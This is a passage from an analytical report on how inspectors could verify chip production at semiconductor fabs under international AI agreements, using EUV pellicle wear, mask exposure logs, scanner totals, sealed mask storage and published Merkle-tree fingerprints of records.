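Lifetimes will also change as scanners become more powerful. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML has raised the power of an EUV source from 600 to 1,000 W and expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030. Each wafer would still need the same dose, so if only the dose mattered, a pellicle could last for as many wafers as before. But the membrane would get hotter and might break sooner. Van de Kerkhof (2024), in *Towards a 1000W-compatible EUV pellicle*, expects such power to put extreme demands on pellicles. Researchers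 are already testing beryllium membranes, according to the contents of SPIE's *Optical and EUV Nanolithography XXXIX* (2026), and a new material would need its own lifetime figures.

### Which chipmakers use EUV pellicles

ASML introduced EUV pellicles in 2016, but they weren't ready when chipmakers began using EUV for 7 nm production in 2018, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV Pellicles Finally Ready*. Some chipmakers went ahead without them, and most were still doing so in 2025.

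In 2023 TSMC said that it had finished building its pellicle infrastructure but had not yet put it into production, and that pellicle lifetime had become a problem with 400 W sources. It has since begun converting Fab 3, an old plant in Hsinchu, to make its own EUV pellicles. Nenni says that a purchased pellicle costs up to about $30,000 and expects TSMC to test its own on N2 and A16. Both processes are newer than the 3 nm process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, so the new plant is not evidence that the masks for today's accelerators have pellicles. A reply in Nenni's forum thread asserts that TSMC has to use pellicles now, which is hard to reconcile with the report that TSMC is reluctant to use them, unless it protects only some masks.

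Samsung seems to be preparing to use EUV pellicles. silentvalue cites a Korean press report that Samsung ordered about $18 million of pellicle-handling equipment for its new fab in Taylor, Texas. The equipment can handle both silicide and nanotube pellicles. But the order doesn't show how many masks will have pellicles, and Chen notes that Samsung was still reporting concerns about pellicle lifetimes in 2025. The evidence for Intel is weaker still. A participant in Nenni's thread writes that Intel has used several generations of EUV pellicles, and that its staff argued for years over whether they were worth the scanner time lost to ruptures.

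Memory makers have been less keen on pellicles. Chan-Uk Jeon told the panel covered by Semiconductor Engineering that they care most about productivity, though he thinks nanotube pellicles may change their minds because these block so little light. Micron uses no pellicles. An inspector probably couldn't use pellicles to count the memory dies that go into accelerators.

These accounts name companies and processes but not individual layers. A fab that used pellicles on only some masks would probably start with those with large reflective areas, since a particle on the dark absorber does little harm. Wiring masks often have more reflective area than masks for small contact holes. Abachy, which reposted AnandTech's article, says that TSMC and Samsung developed ways to work without pellicles when a mask carries several small dies, but that this is riskier when it carries a single large die, such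 as a large accelerator's.

### From pellicles to wafers

If a fab uses pellicles on a known number of layers, the estimate is:

wafers = pellicles used × average mask passes per pellicle ÷ protected layers

Suppose a fab used up 100 pellicles, each of which lasted 5,000 to 20,000 mask passes. Together they lasted 0.5 million to 2 million passes. If the chip has 20 protected EUV layers, each wafer needs 20 passes, so the fab printed 25,000 to 100,000 wafers. At 65 large accelerator dies per wafer, that is 1.6 million to 6.5 million dies before accounting for yield.

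The fourfold range comes entirely from the pellicle's lifetime. Uncertainty about the number of protected layers can widen it further.

| Protected EUV layers | Wafers at 5,000 passes per pellicle | Wafers at 20,000 passes per pellicle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

An inspector who knew only that the fab had used 100 pellicles on between 5 and 20 layers would have a sixteenfold range. A visit to the mask store would quickly narrow that range, because the inspector could see which masks have pellicles.

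silentvalue has done the same sum in the other direction to forecast demand at Taylor. A fab that prints 600,000 wafers a year with 25 EUV layers makes 15 million mask passes. At 7,500 passes per pellicle, it needs 2,000 pellicles. An inspector who saw an order for 2,000 and knew only that each would last between 5,000 and 20,000 passes would estimate annual output at 400,000 to 1.6 million wafers.

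Early breakages make the average pellicle life shorter than the normal life. If 30 of 100 pellicles break after 500 passes and the other 70 last for 10,000, the 100 pellicles represent 715,000 passes instead of the million they would represent if none broke early. A fab that has just started using pellicles may break many of them, so the inspector should use that fab's own recent average, because another company's could be badly wrong.

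Spare stock causes a different error, because a fab may buy 100 pellicles and mount only 40. The inspector can correct for this by counting the unused pellicles.

Bare masks are a more serious problem because they leave no pellicle record. A fab could declare 50,000 wafers, show the right number of used pellicles, and print another 20,000 wafers after taking the pellicles off. At Micron's assumed rate of one added particle per 20,000 wafers, each bare mask would pick up about one particle during the hidden run. The particles might require extra cleanings and ruin some wafers, but a determined government could accept that. A pellicle count therefore can't set an upper limit on output unless inspectors have some other way to know that the fab never prints without pellicles.

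### Purchases and mountings

A pellicle purchase doesn't show which chip a fab is making, because the frames come in standard sizes and the same type of pellicle can go on a mask for an accelerator, a phone chip or a server processor. An order for 100 pellicles shows at most that the fab expects to use EUV masks with pellicles.

Outside suppliers now hold some of these records. Optics & Photonics News reports that ASML, once the only supplier of EUV pellicles, has transferred production to Mitsui Chemicals, and that a few other companies also sell them. These suppliers' invoices will become less useful as evidence once Fab 3 supplies pellicles for TSMC's own masks. An inspector looking for an outside record might then have to rely on purchases of raw materials.

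A mounting record is much more informative than a purchase record because it ties a pellicle to one mask. An inspector who has already matched that mask to a chip can then link the pellicle to the same chip. For example, if mounting records show that 60 of the 100 pellicles went onto masks for a phone chip and 40 onto masks for an accelerator with 20 protected layers, those 40 represent 10,000 to 40,000 accelerator wafers. The purchase record alone would have been consistent with anything from zero to 100,000.

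The inspector doesn't need to know how many layers have pellicles if the records cover each mask separately. If each pellicle lasts for 5,000 to 20,000 wafer passes, an accelerator mask that used up 12 pellicles in a year printed 60,000 to 240,000 wafers. That range is also the estimate of the product's wafer output, provided the fab has no second copy of the mask and never used it without a pellicle. Other layers should give similar numbers once the inspector adjusts for dose, since layers that need more light will probably wear out their pellicles sooner.

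Mounting records could also reveal a false exposure log. Suppose the log shows only 6,000 wafers printed with the mask that used 12 pellicles, or 500 per pellicle. If the fab said that nearly all of them broke early, it should have scanner repair records and pieces of broken membrane to show. If all 20 protected masks used pellicles at that rate, the fab would also have spent $2.4 million to $7.2 million on them at the prices above, or $400 to $1,200 per wafer, which would be a good reason to stop using them.

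Some replacements won't be due to wear. A fab that has to clean an EUV mask may fit a new pellicle afterwards, as it would for an ArF mask. Chen also cites a Samsung warning that a pellicle can keep hydrogen from reaching contaminants on the mask surface, so a mask with a pellicle might need cleaning more often than a bare one. The record should list the reason for each replacement beside the mask's identifier.

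### Used pellicles as exposure meters

Light and plasma change a pellicle before it fails, so an inspector might be able to measure how much exposure each used pellicle received instead of assuming an average life.

The two EUV materials change transmission in opposite directions as they wear. The silicide membrane that Choi, Park and Hong tested lost two percentage points of transmission in four hours, while nanotube membranes transmit more light as plasma etches the tubes away. An inspector who didn't know the material could mistake a heavily used nanotube pellicle for an unusually good new one.

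A simple straight-line estimate for the silicide membrane would be a loss of half a percentage point of transmission per hour of exposure. A used membrane that let through 91 percent of the light would then have had two hours of exposure if it started at 92 percent. But if its transmission when new could have been anywhere from 91.5 to 92.5 percent, the estimate would range from one to three hours. The inspector would need a transmission measurement of that particular membrane from the day the maker finished it.

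An inspector might be able to estimate a pellicle's wear by comparing its centre with its edge, which lies outside the main beam. Lima and colleagues give the dimensions of a full-size pellicle as 110 by 140 mm, slightly larger than the 104 by 132 mm pattern, which leaves a margin of a few millimetres. The comparison would probably understate the wear on nanotube pellicles, because plasma can spread beyond the light and thin the margin too.

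The scanner may hold a second record of the same change. Piliego and colleagues found that drift in the pellicle's transmission was the main reason that printed features became less uniform over time. They corrected for it with DoseMapper, software that adjusts the amount of light across the field. If transmission on each crossing fell from 92 to 90 percent, the scanner would need about 4.5 percent more light to deliver the same dose to the wafer. The logged corrections should therefore rise gradually with a silicide pellicle, fall gradually with a nanotube one, and jump back when the fab fits a replacement. An inspector could compare these jumps with the mounting records to look for pellicles that the fab had left out of the records.

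Calibration exists only for short runs and particular membranes. In the nanotube tests of up to 3,000 wafers, the engineers measured how fast the plasma etched the tubes and related that rate to an off-line test, which is close to what an inspector would need. They used only two membranes, which initially transmitted 89 and 95 percent of the light. In other experiments, membranes made of multiwalled tubes changed less than those made of single-walled tubes under the same exposure, and a coating could more than triple a pellicle's life. Hydrogen pressure also affected the result. A calibration for one product in one scanner model might therefore not hold for another.

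Engineers have also proposed restoring worn nanotube membranes by depositing new material on them. If that became routine, a pellicle could look nearly new after thousands of wafers. The inspector would have to treat each restoration as a reset, like the cleaning that returned Samsung's exposure counter to zero.

SMIC has no EUV scanners, so for Ascend chips only the slow thinning of ArF pellicles could be used to measure exposure. The pellicle removed at each cleaning would show the exposure since the previous cleaning, and adding these exposures would give the mask's total. Transmission alone could mislead, because reflections from the pellicle's two faces interfere and make transmission rise and fall as the pellicle thins. If its refractive index is about 1.4, transmission repeats every 69 nm of thickness. Measuring transmission at many wavelengths would reveal the thickness directly.

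The pellicle's thinning may be too small to measure well. Sakurai and colleagues estimate that a pellicle removed after 70,000 wafers has used 15 percent of its life, and one removed after 5,000 wafers has used 1 percent. They and Miyazaki's team identified the thinning, but their published summaries do not give its rate in nanometres per kJ/cm², so inspectors would have to measure the rate for each film that SMIC uses.

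## Testing a declaration when masks may be hidden

All the evidence so far comes from masks that the inspector knows about. A fab that wanted to hide accelerators could print them with undeclared masks, so the inspector also has to compare the mask records with the work of every scanner in the factory and look for printing that wasn't done with the declared masks.

### Reconciling the whole factory

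Suppose a fab declares that it printed 100,000 wafers last year, 60,000 with phone chips and 40,000 with accelerators. Each wafer needed 70 mask passes. The declared masks therefore account for 7.0 million passes, 4.2 million for phone chips and 2.8 million for accelerators. But the scanner totals add up to 7.35 million.

Some of the extra 350,000 passes probably come from ordinary rework and test wafers. If the inspector allows 2 percent of the declared total for these, or 140,000 passes, the remainder is:

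7.35 million − 7.0 million − 0.14 million = 0.21 million

At 70 passes per wafer, the fab could have printed 3,000 undeclared wafers. With 60 large dies on each, that is 180,000 dies, or 36,000 working dies if one in five works. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Even if each working die had only a tenth of an H100's power, the hidden dies would be enough for 225 clusters at that threshold.

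A slightly larger allowance makes the whole problem disappear.

| Allowance for rework and tests | Unexplained passes | Possible hidden wafers | Large dies before yield losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 280,000 | 4,000 | 240,000 |
| 2% | 210,000 | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| 3% | 140,000 | 2,000 | 120,000 |
| 4% | 70,000 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each percentage point changes the estimate by 1,000 wafers, and a 1 percent error in the scanner total would shift it by 1,050.

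With the mask records, the inspector can divide the known activity between products, which the scanner total alone doesn't allow. But an undeclared mask set has no records, so its use appears only as scanner passes that don't match any declared mask. The inspector couldn't tell from these passes whether the fab had printed accelerators, more phone chips or many test wafers.

Knowing which machines ran the extra passes can help distinguish rework from hidden wafers. A hidden wafer needs every layer printed, while rework probably falls mostly on the layers that are hardest to print. Suppose 30 of the 70 passes per wafer run on immersion scanners and 40 on older machines. If rework caused the extra 350,000 passes, perhaps 300,000 would be on immersion scanners. If 5,000 hidden wafers caused them, 150,000 would be on immersion scanners and 200,000 on older machines. A fab could imitate the rework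 pattern by reprinting difficult layers unnecessarily, but this would widen the gap it was trying to explain.

### How much rework is normal

Fabs can measure their own rework if their production software flags it. FabTime's *Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2021) explains that fab managers can then chart rework as a percentage of all the steps that wafers go through. That percentage would be a much better basis for an allowance than a guess of 2 or 5 percent. In FabTime's worked example, a machine spends two of its 12 processing hours on rework, but these numbers are only illustrative.

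The flag is a yes-or-no entry, so a fab could also apply it to hidden wafers. To catch this, the inspector can check that each flagged wafer number has an earlier entry for the same layer. To pass this check, the fab would have to reuse the numbers of declared wafers and record false reprints for them. Hiding 3,000 wafers this way would take 210,000 false entries, or about two for every wafer the fab declared.

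Rework rates can also change quickly. Semiconductor Digest describes an older fab where automatic process control cut overlay rework by about 75 percent. Overlay rework is the reprinting of layers that don't line up with the ones below. If the invented fab's overall rate fell from 5 percent to 1.25 percent, an inspector still using the old rate could overlook 3,750 hidden wafers.

Smaller changes matter less. Price, Sutherland and Sherman (2016), of the measurement-equipment maker KLA-Tencor, point out that false alarms from a poor measuring tool send good wafers back for needless reprinting. In their example, a better tool reduced unnecessary rework by 0.1 percent. If they mean 0.1 percent of all passes, the same improvement at the invented fab would account for only 100 wafers.

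A fab can also choose to do more rework. Mack (2023) explains that fabs use overlay measurements to predict how many dies they will lose, and reprint the wafers if the loss would be too high. A government that planned to cheat could have the fab reprint wafers for trivial errors for a year while inspectors recorded the rate. The fab could then return to its normal standard and use the spare passes to print hidden wafers. Inspectors should therefore ask for the measurements behind a random sample of reprints, and find out when the fab last changed its limits for reprinting.

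### An independent scanner total

The reconciliation fails if the fab controls both sets of numbers, because it can make them agree. The scanner total therefore has to come from a source the fab does not control.

Equipment makers are one possible source. At a conference in 2023, ASML presented the total number of wafers that its EUV scanners had exposed worldwide. Fred Chen's *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (2023) calculated that each machine averaged 904 wafers a day in late 2022, or fewer than 40 an hour, although ASML reported speeds of 120 to 180. Chen tried several explanations for the gap. In one, the scanners spent 20 percent of their time on production and 20 percent on research, and the world's fabs made about 933,000 production wafers a month. In another, production took 5.3 percent and research 28 percent, and the fabs made about 247,000.

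Chen chose these percentages to fit the total rather than measuring them, but they show that one scanner total can be consistent with a nearly fourfold range of output. Research would be a particular problem for the invented fab, because development work on its production scanners could use far more than 5 percent of the passes. An agreement could require fabs to use separate scanners for research, or to register research masks and log their use.

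ASML's figures covered the whole industry. An inspector would need a total for each machine, and ASML might hesitate to hand over its customers' data. The instruments Baker proposes for chip-making machines could instead go on the machines' power systems. A power meter would be hard to fool through the fab's software, but someone would first have to show that it could distinguish a printing scanner from an idle one.

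The total must also include every scanner. If a fab used a hidden mask set on a hidden scanner, neither side of the calculation would change. To find undeclared machines, Baker proposes searching the fab, comparing the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms, and watching the perimeter for machine components being brought in.

### Four ways to cheat

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to check that each makes no more than a set number of chips, or makes only authorised designs. A fab could break either rule with an undeclared mask set, a false product label, a substituted duplicate or a mask destroyed after use.

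An undeclared mask set is the hardest to find from mask records, because the declared masks' counts, logs and wear would all be genuine. The inspector would need to find an unfamiliar identifier in a scanner's messages, an unregistered plate in a stocker or an order at an outside mask shop. Otherwise, the only evidence of the set would be the unexplained passes.

Inspectors might need a tip to know where to look. Baker found that nuclear inspectors learned of undeclared sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for checking claims about chip production. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less certain, because whistleblowing depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. A hidden mask set would need people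 to prepare the mask data, make the plates, schedule the scanners and test the chips, so a government would struggle to keep the group very small.

The reconciliation can't detect false labels. Suppose the invented fab printed 43,000 accelerator wafers and 57,000 phone wafers but declared 40,000 and 60,000, logging 3,000 accelerator wafers under a phone chip's name. Both kinds of wafer need 70 passes, so the totals would balance. Exposure counts and pellicles would be correct for the mask used, so only the mask's pattern can reveal the false label, as it could have in the Sophgo case if somebody had checked it.

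A more careful fab might print those 3,000 wafers with an undeclared accelerator set and log the passes under its real phone masks. The phone masks' patterns would pass inspection, and the masks would have about 5 percent less wear than their logs implied, a difference far too small for present methods to detect. The inspector would have a better chance of catching this by asking where the phone chips from 60,000 wafers had gone.

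A fab using a substituted duplicate prints with two copies of a mask but declares one, then shows inspectors whichever copy supports its declaration. Because both copies have the same pattern, inspectors have to look for other differences, such as the amount of wear or the positions of small flaws recorded on an earlier visit. Comparing layers would expose a single hidden copy. If the fab duplicated the whole set, however, the layers would still agree, and the missing passes would show up only in the scanner total.

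A shredded mask can't provide physical evidence, but its order should still exist, along with its last stocker and exposure entries. If one accelerator mask is missing and the masks for the other layers each printed 40,000 wafers, the missing mask almost certainly printed about 40,000 too. This inference is impossible if the fab shreds the whole set and deletes its records.

### Investigating past production

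Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and spying, from cooperative verification, in which the inspected state helps show that it has complied. Mask evidence is mostly cooperative, so inspectors would get much more from it if cooperation began before production.

If inspectors arrived at SMIC in 2027 to investigate the Ascend chips it had made since 2023, they would have only the logs SMIC had chosen to keep. SMIC might have discarded its worn masks for ordinary reasons, and the inspectors would have no trusted measurements of the surviving masks taken when they were new. A scanner's lifetime total would also include every other product and all the test wafers from SMIC's early work on the process.

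The inspectors could probably establish which Ascend designs SMIC had printed and roughly when it began printing them. They probably couldn't count the wafers precisely enough to notice if a few thousand were missing. A willing government could help them by making staff and old files available. Baker notes that South Africa's voluntary dismantling of its nuclear programme taught inspectors what they would need to verify that a state had no undeclared facilities.

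If the parties agreed on monitoring in advance, inspectors could register and measure each mask when the mask shop finished it, and install scanner counters before the first declared wafer. The procedure would have to be fast. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, but the same delay for masks would seriously burden a fab that wants its first few layers within 24 hours. A mask shop could instead file an automatic notice, with the measurements attached, as each mask leaves.

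### Keeping and checking masks

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as a working one until an international body certifies its destruction, and nobody may destroy AI chips without oversight. The draft applies this rule to chips, and extending it to masks is an inference, but it would suit them well. A fab could no longer shred a mask and claim that a technician had dropped it, because the mask would stay on the inventory until inspectors had seen the pieces.

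Baker suggests a compulsory storage period before chips are destroyed, so that they would be obsolete or unusable by then. Storing masks would also preserve their wear and flaws for later measurement. Space is unlikely to be an objection, since a thousand masks in boxes measuring 20 by 20 by 5 cm would take up about two cubic metres. The fab and the inspectors could each put a seal on the store, so that neither could open it secretly. Because haze can grow in storage, they should measure the masks before sealing them in and keep the air dry.

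The same arrangement could cover unused spares. An intact seal would be much better evidence that a spare had printed nothing than a lack of visible wear, because a mask used heavily for a year in dry air might show none.

Inspectors would also need to know that the mask in the store was the one they had registered. A barcode isn't enough, since a fab can put the same barcode on two plates. The mask shop could record the positions of a few dozen natural flaws in the pattern, or add a random mark outside the printed area. Repairs and cleaning may remove some flaws, so the inspectors would have to accept a partial match and keep a record of repairs.

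For inspections in general, Baker recommends short notice, random timing and heavy random sampling. The invented fab could do all its printing on about ten scanners. If it used hidden masks for 210,000 of its 7.35 million passes, or 2.9 percent, an inspector who checked the mask in each of ten working scanners would find a hidden one about a quarter of the time. Ten such visits would raise the chance to about 94 percent.

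That calculation assumes the fab spreads the hidden work evenly over the year and can't unload a mask before the inspector reaches the scanner. A fab might print all 3,000 wafers in one short run, and operators could swap masks while the inspectors were still putting on cleanroom suits. A sealed camera at the opening where masks enter each scanner would be harder to evade than inspections.

### Publishing fingerprints of the records

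Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, proposes an inexpensive way to make later edits to a manufacturer's chip records visible. During testing, chipmakers commonly burn into each die a permanent number that typically encodes the batch, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. Cankaya expects TSMC to have a list of these numbers and wants it to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list as soon as possible.

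One reason is the risk from insiders. Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 over the alleged theft of secrets about TSMC's 2 nm process. Cankaya argues that an insider who can photograph confidential files might also be able to alter production records, perhaps to help smugglers.

The fingerprint comes from a structure called a Merkle tree. A computer calculates a hash for each record, joins the hashes in pairs and calculates a hash for each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. To prove later that a particular record was on the list, the company reveals that record and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For 7.35 million records, it would reveal only 23 hashes.

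Cankaya doesn't discuss masks, but the same method would probably work for their records. Every night, the fab could publish the root of that day's exposure, cleaning and storage entries. If it deleted the entries for 3,000 wafers a year later, the remaining entries would no longer produce the published roots. If each entry included a secret random number, the root would not reveal designs, customers or volumes.

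Publishing a root proves only that the fab hasn't changed the record since. Cankaya finds the possibility that the list was false from the start somewhat contrived, because the manufacturer would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. This argument is persuasive for chips that TSMC has already made, but less so for future mask logs, since a fab that knew about the agreement could leave hidden wafers out of the log on the day it printed them.

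*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for data centres that could reduce this problem. Devices on the cables hash all data that enters or leaves, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. In a fab, similar devices could hash each scanner's messages as it sends them. The fab might still rig a scanner to send false messages, but a sealed wafer counter would expose some of this tampering. If the counter advanced by 25 wafers while the scanner reported nothing, the inspector would know that a batch was missing from the messages.

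Chip identifiers and mask logs would be more useful together. An inspector could read an accelerator's identifier through test pins on its circuit board, without opening the package, and look for its wafer in the mask logs. If the fab mixed dies from 3,000 hidden wafers with dies from 40,000 declared ones, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one hidden die about 97 percent of the time. But a government would presumably keep hidden chips out of inspected data centres. The fab could also give a hidden die the identifier of a declared one, but it would have trouble explaining the duplicate.

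Chipmakers may adopt some of these methods for commercial reasons. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* recommends a secure, unchangeable record of every major manufacturing step, partly to combat counterfeit chips.

### What the inspected fab would give away

A fab would have good reasons to resist all this, beyond protecting the designs on its masks. Mask orders can reveal a new product many months before it goes on sale. Exposure logs show how much each customer buys, and rework flags show which layers the fab has trouble printing. SMIC would also worry that the United States could use a list of its customers to choose new sanctions targets. Harack and colleagues call this kind of conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

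Governments have accepted comparable intrusions before. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their technical details. Baker reports that governments would once have considered unannounced nuclear inspections an unacceptable breach of sovereignty, but they later became an important part of the system. A mask agreement could start with published fingerprints, which reveal very little, and add seals and visits once both sides had some experience.

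The parties would also have to decide who holds the records. If the fab keeps them, its secrets are safest, but inspectors then depend on the fab to produce them. ASML could supply scanner totals for its own machines, but not the fab's mask logs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international registry of production volumes, technical specifications and sales records for high-performance AI chips, run by a treaty organisation or a group of chip-producing countries. A registry would make comparisons easy, but a single database of every chipmaker's orders would be an obvious target for spies.

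Harack and colleagues propose running confidential checks in a data centre that both sides have inspected. They intend this for AI computations, but reconciling a fab's records would be much simpler. The fab would submit its mask logs, the inspectors would submit the scanner totals, and the computer would output the number of unexplained passes. At the invented fab, the inspectors would learn that the gap was 0.21 million passes without learning who had bought the other wafers.

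The most workable arrangement is probably to leave the logs and retired masks at the fab, with the masks under joint seal, and give an international body the fingerprints and scanner totals. Inspectors could open the detailed records if the gap exceeded an agreed limit. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The same rule could apply to opening the records, so that no single government could use a small discrepancy to obtain a rival's customer list.

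Negotiators would still have to choose the limit. If they allowed a total gap of 5 percent, the invented fab could hide thousands of wafers every year without triggering an inspection. With a limit of 2 percent, inspectors would open its records this year and might find only that it had an unusually bad year for rework.
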